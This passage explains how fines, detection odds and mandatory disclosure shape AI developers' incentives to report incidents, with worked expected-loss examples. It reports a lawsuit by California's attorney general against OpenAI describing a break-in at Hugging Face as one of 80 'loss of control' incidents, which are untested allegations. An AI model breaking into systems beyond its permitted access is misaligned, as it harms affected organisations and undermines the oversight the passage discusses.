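Larger penalties make a promise more believable only if a regulator can detect a breach. If the fine is 3 percent of revenue and the chance of detection is one in a hundred, the expected loss is 0.03 percent of revenue, which a developer might accept to stay ahead. Reporting duties and evaluators therefore matter even where fines are large.

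California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI in November. He described the break-in at Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI announced its agreements with the four assessors soon after the suit, but it linked them to the commitments it had made in the White House Accord.

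Lawsuits could discourage companies from volunteering bad news. If disclosing an incident gains a developer 1 in trust but adds 3 to what it expects to lose in court, it will stay silent. Now suppose the law requires disclosure, with a penalty of 10 for concealment and a 40 percent chance of detection. The developer then expects to lose 4 by staying silent and a net 2 by disclosing, so it will report the incident. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal messages and training records, including material it would not have chosen to show an evaluator.
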